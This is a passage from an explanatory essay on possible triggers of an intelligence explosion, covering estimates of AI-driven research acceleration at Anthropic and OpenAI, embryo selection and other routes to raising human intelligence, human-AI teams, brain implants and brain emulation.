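For example, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the labour needed for a given pace by 50%, and hiring used to cover that increase. If a company now gets three doublings in the time it once needed for one, it must end that period with about 3.4 times as much labour to keep up the pace. Hiring supplies a factor of 1.5, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 2.25, on top of the gain that caused the initial speedup. Allowing in this way for several months of faster progress, Cotra estimates that labour must increase about tenfold, though she says the figure could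 be much higher or lower.

Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, at everything from reading to typing. Ten times as many employees would achieve less, because they would have to divide the work and coordinate it. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

Cotra says her estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the polls. The agreement adds little evidence, since small changes in her assumptions would move her estimate to fivefold or thirtyfold, and the polls might have given a different figure if staff had answered more carefully. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in the spring, describes even a fourfold speed-up of all employees' activities as very unlikely. Someone who still finds a tenfold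 gain unbelievable can reverse Cotra's argument and conclude that progress has sped up less than METR thinks, or that AI caused less of the speed-up.

Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, used the amount of code produced to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, in a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives code and other work equal weight, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 2.8 if the other work stays the same. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, and AI may well write longer code than people do for the same purpose.

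These figures measure different things, which is why they can range from 2 to 12 without contradicting one another.

| Quantity | Increase | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress on the benchmark index | 1.9-fold | Since October 2025 | Scores of Anthropic's models |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2- to 3-fold | Same | Cotra's inference |
| Effective research labour | About 10-fold | October 2026 | Cotra's inference |
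| Output of a researcher | More than 2-fold | Second quarter of 2026 | Kwa's models |
| Code merged per day | 8-fold | Second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's records |
| Productivity as staff perceive it | About 12-fold | October 2026 | Informal polls |

### The search for bottlenecks

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of individual bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and more data could have changed it again. Anthropic cut METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so other researchers can't check it for mistakes.

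A bottleneck might also be hard to see until the rest of the work has sped up. Suppose waiting for experiments takes 20% of a research project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Waiting then takes about 70% of the remaining time, and even doing everything else instantly would speed up the project by only another factor of 1.4. A company in this position would have seen large gains from AI and no obvious obstacle shortly before the gains ran out.

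METR's finding also does not show that acceleration has no limit. Even if no bottleneck prevents progress from continuing at twice the old rate for a year, it could still not get any faster than that.

### Evidence from OpenAI and from real tasks

METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. OpenAI has published data on tasks closer to everyday research. In November 2026, it reported that its AI systems' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October.

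That is rapid improvement in seven months. Naam concluded in September that OpenAI's figures for real research tasks were flat, and that conclusion is now out of date. But the systems still failed in more than half the attempts. The measure also doesn't show how much faster OpenAI makes progress. A system that fails at half its tasks may save a lot of time if failures waste few resources and are easy to spot, or almost none if someone has to check every result in detail.

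OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework's 2025 edition defined this level as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The rating is a judgment about how much a model can help researchers, and a model could receive it even if the company's overall progress had not doubled.

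Naam revised his argument after the new data, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he no longer claims that real-world ability has stalled. He argues that between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the best-known forecasts implied. The forecasts he used were extrapolations of METR's time horizon and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development. He thinks Google's data on its own use of AI also support his argument.

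The gap he describes is large. By May, METR's time-horizon chart had reached about 16 hours at 50% success, but in October OpenAI's systems still succeeded on slightly less than half of real tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the companies and models differ, but ready-made benchmark tasks are evidently much easier for AI than work of the same length inside a company.

In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made related objections to the time horizon itself in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that it covers only software tasks and that success half the time is far from reliable. He also cited a graph by Naam in which Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. The unreleased Claude models have weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. The point about reliability still stands, and METR's November estimate does not answer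 it, because AECI measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do and gives little information about how the model copes with a long, vaguely specified project.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because of the focus on checkable tasks and possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But it also found that AECI sometimes understates real-world effects. According to Rodriguez, METR's example is mathematics, where benchmark scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

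Naam used little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence and METR's are therefore compatible. Much of AI research involves making programs run faster or raising test scores, which suits the abilities AECI measures. AI could speed up that part of the work while remaining unreliable on the messier tasks in Naam's data.

### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

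Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 edition, the company crosses this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Before reaching the threshold, Anthropic planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor AI activity within the company more closely.

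In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

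Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly, to at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic came to the same conclusion in a later filing for its stock market listing, citing both the current pace and the models it expected to build next.

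The September card is the strongest evidence from inside the company for a lower figure, but later data have largely superseded it. Part of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 came from adding newer models, so the rise does not show that the pace itself increased by that much in six weeks. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stands against the policy.

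### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR's assessment makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI development at one leading company, but a year of progress at twice the old pace can't establish that the feedback loop sustains itself. Suppose research effort suddenly rises tenfold in the earlier example with r at 0.8, where the loop does not sustain itself. Software progress triples in speed and then slows, but takes about 15 months to fall back to twice its original rate. With r at 1.5, the pace would keep rising after the same jump. If benchmark scores were noisy and the stock of chips was growing, an observer could easily confuse the two cases during the first year.

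Cunningham and colleagues' test, a rise in research productivity of about 15% per index point, is more direct. Assuming AI provided no benefit in February 2025, a twelvefold gain would pass the test only if the models had improved by less than about 18 points since then. Anthropic's best public model had already gained 16 points by the release of Opus 4.8, and the staff who reported the twelvefold gain were using a stronger model. Even if the polls were accurate, it would be unclear whether Anthropic had passed the threshold.

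The most informative observation would be progress speeding up again without faster growth in computing or staff to explain it. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and calls still faster progress a significant risk. Anthropic has not released the data others would need to judge those signs.

OpenAI offered one way to make such comparisons easier. In late November, it published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, during pretraining and proposed that companies use it to track the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. But it leaves out the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has occurred. Outsiders would also still need to know how much computing each model used to separate the effect of AI researchers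 from that of more chips.

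## Genetic and medical studies on raising human intelligence

The feedback loop in Good's argument could also involve people with enhanced intelligence, and several companies already sell a first step in that direction. They rank embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body, by predicted intelligence. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026) reports that when the startup Nucleus Genomics released its latest model in September 2026, its founder wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." The company claims an average gap of 14 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

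### Polygenic scores

Thousands of common gene variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher results. A polygenic score adds up the variants that one person carries, weighting each by that estimate.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested such a score on 919 young Greek men and found that it predicted 4.3% of the variation in their cognitive ability. A newer score from the company Herasight predicts 16.4% of the variation among unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, according to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*.

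A genetic score's accuracy among unrelated people can overstate how useful it is for choosing an embryo. Suppose the people of a prosperous region happen to share certain variants and also have good schools. The score will count the effect of the schools as an effect of the variants. But all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same region and the same home, so this part of the score's accuracy doesn't help parents choose between them. Researchers can remove it by comparing siblings. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* made this comparison for school achievement and found that the prediction from a score for cognitive skills shrank by more than a third. The expected gain from choosing an embryo shrinks in the same proportion. Repeated selection and gene editing would rely on the same kind of data, so they have the same weakness.

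### What choosing an embryo gains

The average gain depends on the number of embryos, the spread among siblings and the accuracy of the score. With the 4.3% that Karavani and colleagues measured, the calculation for five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, goes as follows:

1. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of 0.043, or 0.207.
2. Across the population, the score's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.207 × 15, or 3.1 points.
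3. Siblings vary less than strangers. Among one couple's embryos, the standard deviation is 3.1 divided by √2, or 2.2 points.
4. The best of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 1.16 × 2.2, or about 2.5 points.

For the best of ten embryos, the multiplier in the last step is 1.54, so the formula gives 3.4 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues got about 3 when they simulated embryos from real genomes.

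Five years earlier, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) projected a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) gives the sibling spread they used, 7.5 points, and 1.54 × 7.5 is 11.5. The same arithmetic produced a much larger number than in 2019 because they assumed that geneticists could predict all the inherited differences between siblings. Their projection is a limit that the method might approach one day, whereas the 2019 estimate shows what parents could have got at the time.

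| Estimate | Spread of predictions among siblings | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect prediction | 7.5 points | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 2.2 points | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nucleus, 2026 score | 4.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Adding more embryos soon brings little extra gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by supporters of genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred. Improving the genetic score used to select them helps more, but the gain rises with the square root of the variance the score predicts, so doubling the gain requires a score that predicts four times as much variance.

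The result for any one couple can also differ widely from the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a fairly optimistic case, with average parents, ten embryos and a score that predicts 15% of the variation in IQ. The selected child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of falling below 100. They also studied 28 large families with grown children, using height, which scores predict much better. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families.

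The expected gain from embryo selection is smaller in practice because the top-scoring embryo may not survive freezing, implant or come to term. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos before accounting for these losses, and 0.39 and 0.68 points after accounting for them in two real groups of IVF patients.

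### The commercial claims of 2026

Nucleus says that choosing the best of ten embryos instead of an average one gains about 7 points. The company reports that its score explains 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, and the arithmetic is correct, since putting 19% into the calculation above gives 7.1 points. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues forecast that quadrupling the variance explained would double the gain to about 6 points.

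The 19% figure is harder to accept. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using their results on the UK Biobank's verbal-numerical reasoning test as the measure of IQ. The company then adjusted the figure upwards because the test is unreliable, which makes any real relationship look weaker. This correction is standard, but its size depends on how unreliable the test is. If the test's reliability were 0.6, for example, 19% of the variance in underlying ability would correspond to only about 11% of the variance in test results.

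*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical recalculation based on predictive accuracy within families, estimates that selecting among ten embryos would raise IQ by at most about 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper bound at 9. Nucleus's claim lies between these bounds, so it may be too high but is not absurd.

A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be the smartest, as Freedom Bunker reports, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if the 7 points are real, because at the accuracy the company claims, the top-scoring of ten embryos would be the most intelligent only about a quarter of the time.

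In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. According to City News Service's *Super babies*, the oldest known children from polygenic screening are only a little over five, so nobody can yet compare their predicted scores with their adult abilities.

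### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected choosing among embryos to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw far more potential in iterated embryo selection, which would fit many generations into a few years of laboratory work. Scientists would score a set of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones and turn those cells into eggs and sperm within about six months. They would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process, producing a child only from the last round.

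Ten rounds of embryo selection would take about five years, compared with roughly 250 years for ten ordinary generations. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten each round would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. These are upper limits, because selection gradually reduces the genetic variation among the embryos. The 130-point figure also has no clear meaning, since IQ only ranks people against one another and nobody has ever scored 230 (130 points above average) on a properly scaled test.

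Animal breeding offers some support for the idea. Cattle breeders can now judge a bull from its DNA at birth, which shortens the time between generations. Karavani and colleagues note that researchers credit most of the method's success to this shortening. They also note that breeding for production has caused serious health problems in dairy cows and broiler chickens.

The scores might also stop working after a few rounds. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but lie close to DNA that does, and each round of making eggs and sperm separates some of these pairs. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that people three standard deviations above the mean on such a score were one to two standard deviations ahead in cognitive and educational outcomes, and the relationship showed no sign of levelling off. Four rounds at the accuracy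 Nucleus claims would take embryos beyond that range, and researchers have no people with such scores to study.

The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and raised fertile mice from them. In 2018, a team in Kyoto turned human stem cells into oogonia, the cells that develop into eggs, but not into eggs. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to discard about half of their chromosomes. After fertilization, about 9% developed into early embryos, which had chromosome errors. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to turn blood cells into human eggs, but City News Service describes such work as early-stage research. No group has reported completing a round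 of iterated selection in human cells.

### Editing at many sites

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not depend on which embryos a couple produced. However, it requires knowing which variants cause higher intelligence, whereas a score can also use variants that are merely correlated with it. For most of the relevant DNA, geneticists can't yet tell the two apart. Each correct edit would also have a very small effect. If a typical edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits, and each one could damage the genome.

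Animals with almost that many edits exist. In 2023, the company eGenesis reported on pigs with 69 edits, developed to supply kidneys for transplants. Of these edits, 59 disabled copies of the same family of viral sequences, which is much easier than changing 59 unrelated genes. The company edited pig cells in a dish, picked the successfully edited ones and cloned them. Doing the same in people would require human cloning. The first children known to have edited genomes, twins born in China in 2018, had edits aimed at a single gene and meant to protect them from HIV. No one has reported the birth of a child whose genes were edited for intelligence.

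### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs and brain stimulation act on adults within hours, but their effects on cognition are small at best. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised cognitive performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. If the larger effect carried over to an IQ test, it would amount to about 3 points while the drug lasted. In 2015, Horvath and colleagues pooled single-session trials of transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, and found no reliable effect on healthy people's cognition. The evidence for schooling is better than for either, and each additional year brings a lasting gain of roughly one to five IQ points.

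None of this could start an intelligence explosion. A researcher who takes modafinil may concentrate slightly better, but a second dose does not add the same gain again, and slightly better concentration is unlikely to lead to a much better drug.

### Whether biology could start an explosion

Genetic enhancement could in principle lead to further enhancement, provided that some enhanced people became geneticists, but each cycle would be slow. A child whose parents chose an embryo in 2026 would begin a research career in about 2050.

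Iterated selection could make each generation's gain much larger, but it would not shorten this wait, because ordinary scientists would do all the work during the laboratory rounds. Only a strong treatment for adults would shorten the wait, and none exists.

Simple selection also has poor returns. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If geneticists born from selected embryos found the rest, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would rise from about 7 IQ points to about 9. Later generations might add similar amounts, but that would be steady growth over centuries. Iterated selection or editing could have much higher returns, though nobody knows how much faster biology would advance if biologists' IQs were 50 points higher.

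Supporters of this route often point out that a small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. An average gain of 7 points would raise the share above 145 from about 0.13% to about 0.5%. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, makes a similar point in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, imagining a test that triples a child's chance of admission to MIT. The effect would matter to science only if many parents took part. City News Service cites an estimate that hundreds of children worldwide had been born after polygenic screening by 2025. If 500 children were born to parents of average intelligence who had each chosen the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten, two or three of the children would have an IQ above 145.

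### As an alternative to racing on AI

Some people who fear advanced AI see human enhancement as a safer way to greater intelligence. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) called iterated selection strategically relevant to the development of safe AI. More recently, Yudkowsky has argued that governments should halt the race to superhuman AI and that enhanced people may be better able to work out how to build it safely. Enhanced people would presumably still have broadly human motives. The long generation time makes biology a weak trigger, but it would also give society decades to notice problems before the next step.

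METR's estimate suggests that AI progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in speed, so a child selected today would probably grow up too late to help unless governments held back frontier AI for more than 20 years. Enhanced researchers might also use their abilities to make AI more powerful instead of safer. The strongest reason to start now is therefore that AI progress might stall or be halted for a long time.

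Selecting for intelligence can also affect health. Karavani and colleagues warn that higher predicted IQ goes with a higher genetic risk of autism and anorexia, although it also goes with a lower risk of most other psychiatric disorders. Parents could select against such risks at the same time, but if they gave equal weight to four unrelated traits, they would gain only half as much on each than if they selected for it alone. Iterated selection would add the risks of inbreeding and of errors in laboratory-made eggs and sperm, which the first children would bear without having agreed to them.

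The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *A not so new eugenics* that the gap between today's proposals and the eugenics of the past "is not that large at all". Defenders reply that parents would choose freely, whereas earlier governments sterilized people by force. But access is unequal, because a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service, and the scores work less well for people without European ancestry. In 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, while the United States did not regulate its use, so American companies were free to sell predictions of intelligence.

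## Brain implants, brain emulation and human-AI teams

Joining people to machines could raise human abilities much sooner than genetics, because a genetically enhanced child needs two decades to grow up, while an adult can start using a better computer right away. The possibilities range from ordinary teamwork with software to brain implants and, at the extreme, a working copy of a brain on a computer.

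### People working with computers

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers several years before Good described an intelligence explosion. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information, converting other people's data to comparable units and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged results. If a computer had done all of it instantly, Licklider would have had up to 6.7 times as much time for the remaining 15%, a large gain that could happen only once.

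Licklider saw the partnership as an interim stage and conceded that machines alone would do most thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military value by themselves before 1980. On that basis he allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He distinguished the partnership from "humanly extended machines", in which people mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

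In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), proposed a feedback loop in which four to six programmers would develop computer tools to make themselves better at programming, then use those tools to develop the next ones. He chose programmers partly because anyone can test a program by running it, which is also why programming now suits AI agents well. SRI and the US Air Force's research office paid for his study, according to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, and funding for a research centre followed. By 1968, Engelbart's group could demonstrate a mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents.

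Engelbart's loop had a short cycle and produced remarkable tools but, like the chip loop, it was only partly closed because people still decided what to build.

### When a team outperforms its better member

A human-AI team can trigger an intelligence explosion only if it does better than the AI alone. Otherwise the AI is the trigger, and the person is slowing it down.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever member did better alone. They beat the stronger member by 0.46 when that member was the person, but did worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

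In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to ignore it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used equally accurate AI advice for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
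| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Expertise does not fully protect people from bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI made wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones, but their accuracy fell too.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis date from before mid-2023, but newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found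 the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The experiments may underestimate what a practised team can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant made 30 decisions in one session without learning which were correct, so they had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Teams beat their better member by 0.30 when participants received both the correct answers and explanations of the AI's advice, but fell short by 0.31 when they received only the explanations. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero, and no experiment had compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. AI researchers do get feedback on their work, but it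 may take weeks to arrive.

Most of the older experiments also asked the person and the AI to make the same decision, but a research project involves many kinds of work. In the newer analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A laboratory could therefore gain from mixed teams even if AI were better at most steps, as long as people remained better at some. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, which would fit with this.

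In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules the best of them usually makes the play worse.

An AI research team would reach the same point when removing the people no longer made the results worse. This would probably happen for some steps, such as coding, long before it happened for others, such as choosing what to study. People might stay on as supervisors, but AI would then lead the improvement, and the team would be one of Licklider's humanly extended machines. A company could test for this by giving some projects to AI alone and comparing the results with those of mixed teams.

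### A society of people and agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself, and argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organization. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the wider economy.

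Their experimental evidence comes from an earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, who found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a debate between several points of view when they reason about hard problems, and that this debate accounts for their greater accuracy. This supports the claim that good reasoning resembles a discussion. But the whole discussion took place within a single model, so the finding is weak evidence that many separate agents would outperform one large model, and no evidence that people have to take part.

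This account revives Vinge's idea that a computer network and its users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, but relies on familiar mechanisms such as specialization, courts and markets, so the network does not need to become conscious or have a single will. A limitation that Vinge pointed out in 2010 still applies. The human side can't grow beyond a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow. If trillions of agents did most of the thinking, nearly all further growth would come from AI, however important people's institutions had been at the start.

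A society can redesign its own institutions, so improvements in how it is organized could lead to further improvements. People often take years to change an institution, but a group of AI agents could try a new way of organizing itself within hours. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion is in a very real sense "already here", but they don't give a growth rate. Nobody has measured whether better-organized groups of agents are also better at finding further improvements to their organization.

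### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface joins one person to a machine much more tightly. Most current implants read signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads that carry electrodes. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's announcements, explains that users first move a cursor by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they can direct it without thinking about the hand.

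Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when US regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. The implant is still experimental, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

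Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, and several participants have reached that range. One passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by linking letters to imagined movements of their ten fingers. These are Neuralink's own figures, and they describe its best results. In 2023, a Stanford team decoded one patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation, though about a quarter of the decoded words were wrong.

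Writing information into the brain is harder. Electrodes on or in the brain can produce flashes of light or sensations of touch, but nobody knows how to transmit a sentence or an idea this way. The most successful devices use the pathways of the senses. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve. In a trial published in 2025, a retinal implant from Science Corporation improved the vision of 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year.

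Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, which Neuralink patented in November. Surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it and form connections. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would send signals to them. This might avoid the damage threads do when they push brain tissue aside, but a patent doesn't require a working device.

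### Whether a faster link would make anyone more intelligent

According to Vance in *The Merge*, Musk believes people and machines will become one. Much of the appeal of a merger comes from the idea that fingers and eyes are too slow a link between a fast brain and a fast computer.

The brain is the slow part, according to estimates by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarizes their finding that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether people are typing, speaking or solving a Rubik's cube. A very fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit of information, because most letters in English are easy to predict from the letters before them. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second. Each of the six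 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye supplies about 270 bits a second.

If 10 bits a second is the limit of deliberate thought, the best implant users are already near it, and a faster link would be idle most of the time. The comparison is rough, because Neuralink measures how fast users can select targets, while the typist's figure measures the information in a text. By the typist's measure, 40 words a minute is only about 3 bits a second. Implants can therefore still improve as a replacement for hands, but they have little room to become faster than hands.

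Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits a second is far too low for the brain because it leaves out fast unconscious processes, such as those that keep a person balanced. They may well be right about the brain as a whole. But research depends heavily on deliberate thought, so their objection is little reason to think that a faster link would produce better scientists.

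Implants could also be used to improve how the brain itself works. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the brain activity that accompanied successful memories in a small group of epilepsy patients, then stimulated the brain with similar patterns. The patients' performance on memory tests rose by about 35%. Epilepsy often impairs memory, however, so the result may not carry over to healthy people. Nor does remembering more pictures show that an implant would help someone design a better one.

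A third possibility is to connect the brain to a computer that does much of the thinking. In Vinge's paraphrase of the writer David Brin's version, the computer acts as an extra layer of brain while the biological part supplies desires and goals. The combination might be extremely intelligent, but the added intelligence would be in the computer. A researcher without an implant could type the same goals into the same computer, so the implant would save some time, but the AI would be the trigger.

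Implants also do badly on the three tests. To close the loop, they would have to make their users better at designing implants than other engineers, but current trials aim to restore lost abilities. The cycle is slow, since Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial. Software updates are much faster, but new electrodes require another operation. The returns will be unknown until a device improves someone's thinking beyond the normal healthy level.

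### Scanning and reconstructing a brain

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain with a computer simulation of it. In the usual plan, a machine cuts a preserved brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice. Software then follows every neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. To turn it into an emulation, researchers have to write equations for how each neuron and synapse behaves and run them together on a computer.

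In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. AI software did most of the tracing, but people still needed about 33 person-years to correct its mistakes. Six months later, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 523 million synapses. The consortium had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron does with how it is connected.

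The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The images of the cubic millimetre of mouse brain took up about 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes). A human brain has roughly 1.2 million times that volume, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about two billion terabytes.

### Why a wiring map is not a working model

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring map in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. A map shows where the synapses are, but doesn't directly show how strong they are, how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change with learning. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread in ways the map did not predict. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift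 to cells they have no synapse with. Such chemicals can change how a circuit behaves. In crabs, they switch a network of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach from one rhythm to another.

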